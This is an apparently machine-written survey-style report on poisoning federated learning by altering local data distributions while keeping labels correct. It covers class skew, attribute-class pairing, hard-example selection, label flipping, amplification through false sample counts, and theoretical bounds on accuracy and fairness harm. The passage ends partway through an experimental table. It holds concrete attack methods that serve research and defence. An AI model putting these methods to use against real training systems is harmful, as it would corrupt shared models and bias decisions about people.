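# Poisoning federated learning by altering the distribution of local data: effects on accuracy and bias

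## Federated learning and the ways a client can alter its data

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server, which combines the clients' models into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to improve image and language models using the photos people take and the words they type on their phones, which people have good reasons not to upload. Hospitals and banks are the other standard example, since the law often keeps them from pooling patient records or transactions.

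This privacy creates a weakness, because only the client knows what data it trained on. An attacker can damage or bias the global model by training on bad data, which is called poisoning. The best-known form is mislabeling examples. But an attacker can also keep every label correct and change only which examples the client trains on, or their proportions. For example, the data might contain mostly cats, only men, or no vans except red ones. The literature has no settled name for this kind of poisoning, so this report calls it a "distribution attack".

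### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard algorithm and also the work of McMahan and colleagues, a round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains this model on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into small batches and, batch by batch, moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. It may go through its data several times.
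3. The client sends back its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the number $n_k$.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in the round. The weights follow from the training goal, which is to minimise $f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average error on client $k$'s data. This weighting counts every example equally, whichever client holds it. An attacker who changes client $k$'s data changes $F_k$ and influences the result with weight $n_k/n$.

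Each client's share of the average depends on how many examples it reports. Suppose ten clients hold 500 examples each, so that each has a weight of one tenth. If one of them claims 5,000 examples, its weight rises to 5,000/9,500, or 53%, more than the other nine combined. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) describes an attack in which a client declares a very large number of samples to take over the shared model. Some implementations avoid this problem. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) averages all clients equally, so a false count does not increase a client's weight.

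So the server receives only parameters and a count. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that this leaves a malicious client free to alter its local data however it likes. The server can look for traces that the data leaves in the parameters, but this may be impossible if the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), such protocols also cannot ensure that a client's submission is well formed.

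### Honest clients differ too

Real clients' datasets differ in distribution even when nobody has tampered with them. One person's phone holds that person's photos, and a hospital that specialises in a disease has many patients with that disease. An attacker's strange dataset therefore stands out less than it would if every client held a random sample from one common pool. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when all examples come from the same distribution and none depends on another. Client datasets that differ from one another in distribution are non-IID. McMahan and colleagues note that with IID data the local error $F_k$ in the formula above equals the overall error $f$ in expectation, while in the non-IID setting it "could be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f".

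Skewed client data hurts accuracy even with no attacker present. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, attribute the harm to drift. Local training pulls each client's model towards whatever suits that client's data, and the average of these models can be far from what suits all the clients. In their tests, accuracy was worst when each client held a single class, while differences in the amount of data or the look of the inputs had little influence on FedAvg's accuracy. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. Plain FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy in their most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for training on the pooled data. An experiment that puts an attacker among honest clients with badly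 skewed data has to separate the attacker's damage from these losses.

Real federated datasets are hard to get, so most researchers split a public dataset among simulated clients. They usually do this with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how even the lists are. Hsu and colleagues draw each client's class proportions from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the class distribution of the whole population. As α grows towards infinity, every client's proportions approach $p$. As α shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with one class, chosen at random.

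They gave each of 100 clients 500 images. The counts below are invented, but they are typical of what one such client would get:

| α | plane | car | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck | similarity to whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 47 | 53 | 50 | 44 | 55 | 51 | 49 | 52 | 46 | 53 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 350 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 0.43 |
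| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 483 | 17 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last column shows the cosine similarity between a client's class counts and those of all clients combined, a measure taken from *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). A value of 1 means the client's classes have the same proportions as the combined data. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible value is 0.32, which occurs when a client has only one class.

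The same value of α can mean different degrees of heterogeneity in different papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1})$, without dividing α among the classes, and describes α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With ten classes, that corresponds to α = 5 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues. Li and colleagues instead split each class across the clients, so clients also end up with different amounts of data and therefore different weights in FedAvg. One solution is to measure the finished split. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hellinger distance between the clients' class distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.0 at α = 1000 and 0.9 at α = 0.03, where some clients had no examples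 of certain classes.

A low α makes an attacker harder to spot. A client that discards nine of its ten classes stands out at the α in the first row but looks ordinary at the α in the last. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) accordingly lists non-IID data among the conditions that make poisoning more dangerous.

### Four ways to alter a local distribution

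Each training example has an input $x$ (a photo), a label $y$ (van) and often membership of some group $a$. The group can be a colour or, in data about people, sex or region. A client's local data distribution is the joint probability of all three, which splits into factors:

$$P(x, y, a) = P(y)\; P(a \mid y)\; P(x \mid y, a)$$

In words: how common each class is, how the groups are spread within each class, and what the inputs look like within each class and group. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* sorts honest differences between clients in much the same way, though without the group term. An attacker can bend any of these factors just by choosing examples. Take a client that trains on 100 images of vans and SUVs in two colours:

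| Dataset | Red vans | Yellow vans | Red SUVs | Yellow SUVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Class proportions skewed | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| One group only | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Attribute paired with class | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Difficult examples | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Skewing the class proportions changes $P(y)$. For example, vans might go from half the data to nine tenths, but they are still half red and half yellow, and each kind of vehicle looks the same as before.

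Keeping only one group changes $P(a)$, since every remaining example in the toy dataset is red, but leaves the class proportions within that group, $P(y \mid a)$, unchanged. The overall class proportions also stay the same in the toy example, but only because both colours had the same mix of vehicles. If a bank trains only on male borrowers, the overall repayment rate in its data becomes the men's rate. In *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, Rance and Svoboda (2023) imagine a motive for such an attack: several drug companies train a shared model, and one of them wants it to work well for its own drug and badly for everyone else's. The attacker then trains only on examples with the favoured attribute. In their experiment the attribute was the class itself, airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, so the attack amounts to an extreme skew of $P(y)$.

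Pairing an attribute with a class is harder to detect. The client still has 50 vans and 50 SUVs, and 50 red vehicles and 50 yellow ones, but now every van is red and every SUV is yellow. Only the link between colour and class has changed, as described by $P(a \mid y)$ and $P(y \mid a)$. Even if the server could see the class and colour totals, it would find nothing wrong with either. Yet a model trained on these images can classify them by colour alone, without learning what a van looks like.

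The last row has the same counts as the first, but $P(x \mid y, a)$ has changed because the attacker has picked the hardest images of each kind, such as vans half hidden behind trees and SUVs at odd angles. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack based on this idea. It scores the difficulty of an example by its expected error, which it splits into bias (how far models miss on average) and variance (how much the prediction changes with the training set). The attacker uses a separate model to help choose the examples, and the client then trains on those with high loss, meaning large error. The attack aims to keep the client's training error low, like an honest client's, while making the global model less accurate on ordinary cases. In practice, this selection will usually shift the class proportions too, since some classes are harder than others.

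BadSampler needs to read the local data but does not change it. Ordinary training draws each of the $N$ examples with the same probability, $1/N$, so that the average batch gradient points in the same direction as the gradient over the whole dataset. BadSampler makes this sampling biased. Liu and colleagues call this data poisoning, though it could equally be called tampering with the training procedure. They start from a calculation in which the order of the batches alone changes the trained model, so some of the harm may come from the order of the examples rather than their selection.

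All four alterations leave each example with its true label. When the photo determines the label, $P(y \mid x)$, the rule that connects inputs to labels, therefore stays the same. In data about people, the input may not determine the label. For example, two loan applicants can have identical records even though one repaid and the other did not. A client that keeps mostly the applicants who repaid shifts $P(y \mid x)$, even though every label is still true.

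### Label flipping and other attacks

Label flipping gives training examples of one class the label of another. In the version Tolpegin and colleagues tested, each malicious client relabels all its examples of a source class, for instance labelling every airplane as a bird. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) writes this as a change from $(x, y)$ to $(x, y')$, with the input unchanged. Label flipping directly attacks $P(y \mid x)$, but it also changes the class counts. A client with 50 airplanes and 50 birds ends up with no examples labelled airplane and 100 labelled bird. Some of the damage could therefore come from the missing airplanes rather than the false bird labels, and separating the two effects requires an experiment that removes airplanes without relabelling them.

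A clean-label attack is any poisoning that leaves the labels correct, though it may still alter the inputs. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, defines clean-label attacks as ones that add perturbations to the inputs, too small for a human expert to notice. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes an attacker who takes benign samples, overwrites selected features with extreme values typical of malicious ones, and keeps the label "benign", which may no longer be correct. BadSampler is also called a clean-label attack, but it changes neither the inputs nor the labels. Distribution attacks also leave both unchanged, so results from attacks that alter inputs are weak evidence of how distribution attacks behave.

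A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a small mark that the attacker adds to the image or a feature that occurs naturally, as when a model classifies all green cars as birds but all other cars correctly. The model relies on colour here, as it does with the red vans, but it learns something false about green cars, whereas the red vans in the other dataset are all correctly labelled.

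In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training procedure or the update. Altered data lead to an altered update, so a client that writes the update directly can achieve anything it could through its data. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* concludes that data poisoning is always the inferior choice. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger, though it cites no formal result, but it adds that many more clients may be in a position to poison data than to rewrite updates. Someone who can influence what a phone or a sensor records needs no access to the training software.

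Attackers who alter their data often also manipulate what they send to the server, usually through amplification. They enlarge the malicious update, or its weight in the average, so that the honest updates do not dilute it. For example, a client can claim to have 5,000 examples instead of 500. Rance and Svoboda instead train on one-sided data to find the global model they want, estimate what the honest clients will send, and then solve the FedAvg formula for the update that will move the average to that model. The one-sided data determine the direction of this attack, but its strength comes from amplification, so the harm it causes does not show how much harm one-sided data would do alone.

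### Measures of damage

Overall accuracy is the share of test examples that the global model classifies correctly. It can fall only slightly even when the model fails on an entire class. Per-class recall is the share classified correctly within one class, $TP/(TP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts the examples of that class that the model recognises and $FN$ those it misses. When Tolpegin and colleagues flipped labels on 40% of the clients in a CIFAR-10 experiment, recall for the class under attack fell to 0%, while overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%.

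In this literature, bias means a gap between classes or groups, and papers measure different gaps. The simplest is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst classes. If the model recognises 92% of ships and 60% of cats, the gap is 32 percentage points. Rance and Svoboda compare accuracy on the favoured attribute with accuracy on the whole test set. Because the whole test set includes the favoured examples, the gap looks smaller than it would in a comparison with the remaining data.

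For decisions about people, two other measures are common. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts the favourable outcome, such as approval of a loan. If the model approves a share $r_0$ of one group and a share $r_1$ of the other, the gap is $|r_0 - r_1|$.

The equalized odds gap accounts for who deserved the outcome by comparing the groups' true positive rates (approvals among people who would repay) and false positive rates (approvals among people who would not). Papers combine these two differences into one number in various ways, such as taking the larger. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that targets demographic parity, and also reports a significant increase in "EOD", an abbreviation that some papers use for the equalized odds difference and others for the difference in true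 positive rates alone.

Equalized odds and demographic parity can give different results for the same model. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. A model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. Its equalized odds gap is zero, but it approves 62 people in the first group and 48 in the second, a demographic parity gap of 14 points. A perfect model, which approved exactly those who would repay, would have a gap of 20 points. A demographic parity gap after an attack is therefore evidence of harm only when compared with the gap of the same model trained without the attacker.

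## What theory says about attacks with correctly labelled data

### An example with two classes

Suppose a model sorts examples into two equally common classes, A and B, using a single measurement $x$. The measurement is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, but its mean is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. The two distributions overlap, so no rule classifies every example correctly. The best rule is to choose A when $x$ is above 0 and B otherwise, which misclassifies 15.9% of each class.

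When a malicious client joins, we can treat FedAvg, as a first approximation, as training one model on everyone's pooled data, in which the attacker's examples carry a share $w$ of the weight. At a measurement $x$, the density of class A is $e^{2x}$ times that of class B. The best rule for the pooled data therefore predicts A when $e^{2x}$ times the proportion of A exceeds the proportion of B.

An attacker who submits only genuine examples of A raises the proportion of A in the pool from 1/2 to $(1+w)/2$ and cuts that of B to $(1-w)/2$. The boundary moves down from 0 to

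$$x = -\frac{1}{2} \ln\frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

A label flipper with the same weight keeps an honest half-and-half mix of inputs but labels all its Bs as A. Of the inputs that really come from class B, a fraction $w$ now carries the label A and the rest the label B. The model answers A when $e^{2x} + w > 1 - w$, which puts the boundary at

$$x = \frac{1}{2} \ln(1-2w)$$

The table gives the share of each class that the model then gets wrong.

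| Attacker's weight $w$ | Skewing: A | Skewing: B | Skewing: average | Flipping: A | Flipping: B | Flipping: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.1 | 13.6% | 18.4% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 11.5% | 21.3% | 16.4% | 10.5% | 22.8% | 16.6% |
| 0.4 | 7.7% | 28.2% | 18.0% | 3.6% | 42.3% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 32.6% | 19.3% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

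Both attackers submit only examples labelled A. For a small attacker, the two attacks have almost the same effect, because both formulas give a shift of about $w$. At $w = 0.1$, the attacker with correct labels moves the boundary 90% as far as the label-flipping attacker. At $w = 0.4$ it moves the boundary only 53% as far, and at $w = 0.5$ the label-flipping attacker makes the model predict A for every input.

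A small attack barely changes the average error, because the honest boundary is where that error is lowest and a small shift in either direction raises it only slightly. In this example, an attacker with weight $w$ raises the average error by about $0.12w^2$ and widens the gap between the two classes by about $0.48w$. An attacker with a tenth of the weight therefore opens a gap of about 5 percentage points and lowers overall accuracy by about 0.1 points. This kind of attack should cause noticeable bias well before it noticeably reduces accuracy.

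An attacker with enough data can also match the label flipper's attack using only correct labels. Because the classes overlap, some genuine As have measurements typical of B. If the attacker picks half its As so that their measurements follow class B's distribution, its dataset is indistinguishable from the flipper's. Finding enough of these As is difficult because a measurement near −1 is 7.4 times rarer in class A than in class B, and one near −2 is about 55 times rarer. This attack both skews the class proportions and selects difficult examples, and it works only to the extent that the classes overlap.

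### Classes that do not overlap

When the means are moved out to +3 and −3, the classes barely overlap and skewing has almost no effect. Without an attacker, the rule misclassifies 0.13% of each class. An attacker with half the weight changes that to 0.07% of A and 0.24% of B. If the classes do not overlap at all, each input can belong to only one class, however rare that class becomes. The best rule therefore stays the same unless the attacker has all the weight and one class disappears.

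Label flipping also leaves the best rule unchanged here when $w$ is below 0.5, because honest labels outnumber false ones at every B input. Above 0.5, the best rule assigns every B input to A. The attacks therefore differ most when the attacker has most of the weight, which in federated learning usually requires many malicious clients or some form of amplification.

All this assumes unlimited data. For finite data, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, prove something similar. In their model nature draws $n$ clean examples, and an attacker looks at them and adds as many others as it likes, all correctly labelled. The learner then picks any rule that fits the whole dataset perfectly. Its expected error on clean data is at most of order

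$$\frac{d}{n} \log\frac{n}{d}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. The number of added examples does not appear in the bound. The reason is simple: the attacker cannot make the true rule look bad, because the true rule fits every example it adds. Without an attacker the best possible learners reach an error of order $d/n$, so the attacker costs at most the logarithm. With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$ that is a factor of about 7.

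Some more sophisticated learners do much worse. Larsen and colleagues show that the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which is close to optimal on clean data, can be wrong a quarter of the time once the attacker has added $n$ correct examples, even when $d = 1$. Its guarantee requires every training example to be interchangeable with the test example, and the attacker's additions break this condition. If the attacker must choose its examples without seeing the clean ones, the algorithm recovers its normal error rate. A malicious client is between an attacker that sees the clean data and one that doesn't, since it never sees the other clients' data but receives a model trained on them every round.

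Other learners lose no accuracy when an attacker adds correct examples. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) calls a learner insertion-stable if more correct examples can only shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong. One example is a learner that answers A only inside the smallest interval containing all the As it has seen. A new A either falls inside that interval or extends it towards the true one, and a new B changes nothing. The paper also reports a proof by Mehrotra that for some sets of rules no learner can avoid the logarithmic penalty.

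These results have little direct bearing on neural networks. A large network can often fit any labelling of its training set, so $d$ exceeds $n$ and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The bound also holds only if a rule exists that classifies everything correctly and the honest examples all come from the test distribution.

### Where the pooled-data approximation fails

FedAvg is equivalent to training on pooled data if each client takes a single gradient step on all its data per round, since the weighted average of the clients' gradients is then the gradient on the pooled data. In practice, clients take many steps per round. A client that holds only examples labelled A can keep reducing its own loss by assigning A a higher and higher probability, because it has no examples of other classes that would penalise this.

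Suppose the rule in the example is "answer A when $2x + b > 0$" and the clients adjust only $b$. The honest clients return $b = 0$, while the attacker trains for many steps and returns $b = 5$. With $w = 0.1$ the average is 0.5, so the boundary moves by 0.25, compared with 0.10 on pooled data. This kind of drift can do damage even when the classes do not overlap.

The attacker's weight also changes from round to round. If the server picks 10 of 100 equal clients each time, one attacker has a weight of 0.1 in about one round in ten and no weight in the rest. A model released just after a round that includes the attacker may be more skewed than the attacker's 1% share of the data suggests. A very simple model is another exception, because it may have to trade errors in one class against errors in the other even when a more flexible model could separate the classes. The calculation also doesn't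 apply to a server that uses robust aggregation, because that server does not take a plain average.

### An attack that works on any learning procedure

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proves that correctly labelled data can harm any training procedure that sometimes fails even without an attack. The theorem covers any number of parties, any learning algorithm and any built-in defence.

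In the $(k,p)$-poisoning model, $m$ parties take turns submitting training data, each from its own distribution, and a fixed procedure trains a model on all of it. The attacker picks $k$ parties at the start. Whenever one of them submits an example, the attacker may draw it from a different distribution within statistical distance $p$ of the honest one. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Raising the share of vans in a client's data from 50% to 90% shifts its distribution by 0.4, and removing nine of ten equally common classes shifts it by 0.9. With $p = 1$, the attacker fully controls what the chosen parties submit.

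In the attack that Mahloujifar and colleagues construct, every example submitted is one the honest party could have produced, so the attacker's labels are correct if the honest party's are. The attack changes only how likely each example is, which makes it a distribution attack in the strict sense.

The attacker first chooses a bad outcome, such as a model that misclassifies a particular patient. Let $\mu$ be the probability of this outcome without an attack. When one of its parties has to submit data, the attacker does the following:

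1. It draws a candidate from the party's honest distribution and invents honest data for all the submissions still to come.
2. It runs the training to the end on this imagined data. If the outcome is bad, it submits the candidate. Otherwise it discards everything and goes back to the first step.

This is rejection sampling. The probability that a candidate ends up in the submission is proportional to its probability under honest sampling times the chance that training goes wrong once it is included.

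Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and it fails to recognise a rare disease only if none of them submits a case. Each hospital has a 74.1% chance of having no case in its data, so the model fails with probability $0.741^{10}$, or 5%. A malicious hospital that uses rejection sampling discards every candidate dataset that contains a case, because no such candidate leads to failure. It therefore always submits a dataset without the disease, which raises the probability of failure to $0.741^9$, or 6.7%.

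The general bound gives the same number. If the attacker controlled every submission, rejection sampling would reproduce exactly the datasets of the unlucky honest runs that end badly. Those runs make up a fraction $\mu$ of all honest runs, so each would become $1/\mu$ times as likely, and failure would be certain. The factor $1/\mu$ is a product with one term for each submission. Now let the attacker control each submission with probability $q = pk/m$, by corrupting $k$ parties at random and tampering with a fraction $p$ of what they send. The geometric mean of the resulting factors, taken over all the choices the attacker might have made, is $(1/\mu)^q$. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean. On average, then, the attack makes each bad run at least $(1/\mu)^q$ times as likely, and the total probability of failure rises to at least

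$$\mu \cdot \left(\frac{1}{\mu}\right)^{q} = \mu^{1-pk/m}$$

Since the average over all choices of $k$ parties reaches this value, at least one choice does. With $p = 1$, $\mu = 5\%$ and an attacker who controls one party in ten, the bound is $0.05^{0.9} = 6.7\%$. An attacker who controls half the parties can raise a probability of 1% to 10%. The formal theorem subtracts a small $\varepsilon$, which the attacker can make as small as it likes by computing for longer.

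*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version, states a stronger theorem that would let one party in ten raise a failure probability from 5% to 14.5%. The proof leads to $\mu^{1-pk/m}$, but its last step drops a factor of $\mu$ when simplifying this expression. The hospital example confirms that the theorem is wrong, since no correctly labelled dataset from one hospital can raise the probability above 6.7% there.

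For a fixed $\mu$, the increase in failure probability is of order $pk/m$, so it grows with the attacker's share of the parties. It also depends on $\mu$. An attacker who controls one party in ten can raise a failure probability of one in a million only to about four in a million, and if the failure never happens without an attack, the theorem guarantees no increase.

The guarantee for overall accuracy is weaker still. The attacker can raise the expected error by at least $\frac{pk}{2m}\nu$, where $\nu$ is the variance of the model's error from one honest training run to the next. If the error typically varies by one percentage point between runs, $\nu$ is 0.0001, and when one participant in ten is an attacker, the guaranteed increase in error is 0.0005 percentage points. So the theorem is informative about specific failures that already happen occasionally, but hardly at all about average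 accuracy.

The attacker also needs a lot of information and computing power. It must be able to sample from every party's honest distribution to simulate the rest of training. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an attacker can learn about other parties over time, and that cryptographers also define security against attackers who know more than real ones probably would. The attacker needs to see only the effect of the honest parties' data on the shared model, not the data itself, so secure aggregation does not stop the attack. With $\mu = 5\%$, each submission takes about 20 simulated training runs at the start of the attack. The proof in the 2018 version allows far more, up to about 780 million attempts per submission with 1,000 submissions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This is still polynomial time, but nobody could run that many attempts with a neural network.

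The theorem does not show that a simple attack, such as submitting only one class, achieves the bound. It also gives only a minimum for the harm, not a maximum, so it does not compare correct labels with false ones. An attack with a small $p$ can still be easy to notice, because the limit applies to each example separately and small shifts add up. A client that draws vans with probability 60% instead of 50% has shifted its distribution by only 0.1, but among 500 examples it will have about 300 vans, where an honest client would have 250, give or take 11. Anyone who could see the data would notice the difference, but in federated learning the server cannot see the data.

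### Learning under clean-label attack

The positive result of Larsen and colleagues is compatible with the negative result of Mahloujifar and colleagues. A learner's overall error can stay low under attack while the attacker chooses which inputs it still gets wrong.

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who knows the training set and the target input, and who adds correctly labelled examples to make the model get that input wrong. They define the attackable rate as the share of test inputs for which some set of these additions would succeed.

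The attackable rate can be 100% even when the error rate is 1%. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true label is always B, and the training set has 99 evenly spaced examples. The learner is designed for data in which the As, if there are any, form a single interval, and it labels the longest interval that contains no B example as A. The examples leave 100 equal gaps, so the learner mislabels one gap, or 1% of the inputs. An attacker who wants a certain input labelled A adds a correctly labelled B in the middle of each of the other 99 gaps, which makes the gap around the target the longest. The model still mislabels 1% of the inputs, but the attacker's target is now among them.

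A learner that chose the smallest interval that fits the data would have prevented this, because the attacker could not create any new errors. For many sets of rules, however, no good learner exists. Blum and colleagues prove that linear classifiers in two or more dimensions are not robustly learnable, meaning that no amount of data guarantees a low attackable rate. In their construction for three dimensions, all honest examples lie on a circle on the surface of a ball and have the same label. The attacker adds examples whose correct label is the opposite one, on a second circle of the same size that touches the first at the target point. Since the two circles are mirror images, no learner can distinguish the honest one from the attacker's, and it can only guess the label of the point they share.

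Linear classifiers are robustly learnable when there is a margin, an empty strip between the classes, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For support vector machines, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, the number grows this fast even when the attacker can add only one example.

If the attacker can add at most $t$ examples, the learner can defend any set of rules with finite VC dimension $d$ by splitting the data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. The attacker can spoil at most $t$ of the blocks. This defence needs about $dt/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithms, to reduce the attackable rate to $\varepsilon$, and Blum and colleagues show that some sets of rules need that many. For those sets, the attackable rate is about $d$ times the ratio of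 the attacker's examples to the honest ones, so collecting more data does not help if the attacker's contribution grows in proportion.

Replacing examples also differs from adding them. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) considers an attacker who can replace each training example with probability $p$, again using correct labels. According to the paper, problems that are learnable without an attack usually remain so, provided that some rule classifies everything correctly, because a fraction $1-p$ of the honest distribution always survives. But if the attacker can choose which examples to replace, learning may become impossible, even with the same limit on their number, because the attacker can remove every example of some rare but important kind.

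A malicious client cannot delete other clients' data, but if it is the only one that holds a certain kind of example, it can remove that kind from the training entirely by withholding it. A specialist hospital could do this with its records of patients with a rare disease. The harm a client can do by omission therefore depends on how the honest data are spread among the clients, and it is greater when the data are non-IID.

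Nearly all of this work assumes that the input determines the label. Blum and colleagues exclude noisy labels because it is unclear what "clean-label" should mean when labels are noisy. The assumption rules out loan applicants with identical records and different outcomes, as well as the overlapping classes of the first example, where skewing did the most damage. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) proposes a definition for noisy labels and proves error guarantees for a very simple case. In that case, the rules to be learned are thresholds on an interval, the noise is random, and the learner may decline to answer when its prediction is uncertain.

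### Small groups

Fairness is easier to attack than accuracy when one group is small. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider an attacker who can replace a random fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples with anything at all. Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population. They show that for some learning problems, whatever the learner does, the attacker has at least an even chance of raising the demographic parity gap by

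$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0(1-P_0)(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\}$$

More data does not reduce the damage. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples widens the gap by 2 percentage points if both groups are equally large, and by 10.6 points if the smaller group makes up 5% of the population. The error rate rises by about 1 point in both cases. In a second theorem, the attacker leaves accuracy at its optimum and still adds $\alpha/2P_0$ to the gap, or 10 points when the smaller group makes up 5%, so checking only the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack. Similar bounds hold for the difference in true positive rates, with $P_0$ replaced by the share of people who are in the smaller group and deserve the favourable outcome.

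These lower bounds do not carry over directly to distribution attacks, because the proof of the first theorem requires false labels. The proof uses two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of people. The attacker adds examples of these people with the labels and group memberships swapped, until the two populations look the same in the data. The learner then cannot tell which population it has and picks the wrong model half the time.

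Konstantinov and Lampert also describe learning algorithms that, with enough data, keep the damage within a constant factor of the lower bounds. These guarantees cover attackers who label everything correctly, since they are a special case. However, the guarantees don't extend to plain FedAvg, because they are for algorithms that optimise fairness along with accuracy.

The effect of an attack can depend on group size even when all the labels are correct, as the two-class example shows. Suppose A is borrowers who repay, B is those who do not, and the model approves everyone it classifies as A. The model uses each applicant's group as an input and learns a separate boundary for each group. The attacker holds 1% of the data, all of it true records of people from the small group who did not repay. If that group makes up 5% of the honest data, the attacker supplies 17% of the group's training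 data. The group's approval rate falls from 50% to 45.9%, and the rate among those who would repay falls from 84.1% to 79.7%. Nothing changes for the other group, so the demographic parity gap is 4.1 points. The model's overall error rises by only 0.02 points. If the targeted group makes up half the population, the same attack produces a gap of only 0.5 points.

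## Experiments that compare altered sampling with altered labels

### One attacker, with and without false labels

According to the two-class calculation, a small attacker with correct labels can do nearly as much harm as one with false labels if the classes overlap, but very little if they do not. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of attack in an experiment. The attacker adds real records to the training data. In "adversarial sampling" it can only choose which records to add, while in "adversarial labelling" it can also flip their labels. The model was a logistic regression, trained centrally on all the data.

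The experiments use two standard datasets from fairness research. COMPAS has 5,278 records of criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend. Adult has 48,842 census records, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute is race in COMPAS and gender in Adult. In the main results, the attacker adds 10 records for every 100 clean ones, so it supplies 9.1% of the training data.

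The attacker knows the clean data, the type of model, the training settings and any fairness constraint. It takes records from a pool of candidates one at a time, each time choosing the record $(x, y)$ with the highest value of

$$\epsilon\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\,\Delta\big(\theta,\ D_c \cup \{(x,y)\}^{\epsilon n}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the attacker's own copy of the model, $\theta$, on the candidate record, and $\epsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean data. $\Delta$ is the equalized odds gap, measured on the $n$ clean records $D_c$ plus $\epsilon n$ copies of the candidate. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts, and Chang and colleagues set it to zero against models with no fairness constraint. After picking a record, the attacker trains its copy one step further and picks the next.

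They also attacked models with a fairness constraint. One method trains a model while keeping the equalized odds gap on the training data below a chosen limit, and another adjusts a finished model until that gap is zero. The table gives accuracy and then the equalized odds gap in percentage points, both on test data. The figures are averages over 100 runs for COMPAS and 50 for Adult.

| Dataset | Attack | No constraint | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 0 |
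|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 93.7%, gap 21 | 93.5%, gap 6 | 87.4%, gap 7 |
| COMPAS | Chosen records, true labels | 87.6%, gap 26 | 73.1%, gap 37 | 71.6%, gap 53 |
| COMPAS | Chosen records and labels | 84.8%, gap 28 | 71.0%, gap 39 | 70.1%, gap 55 |
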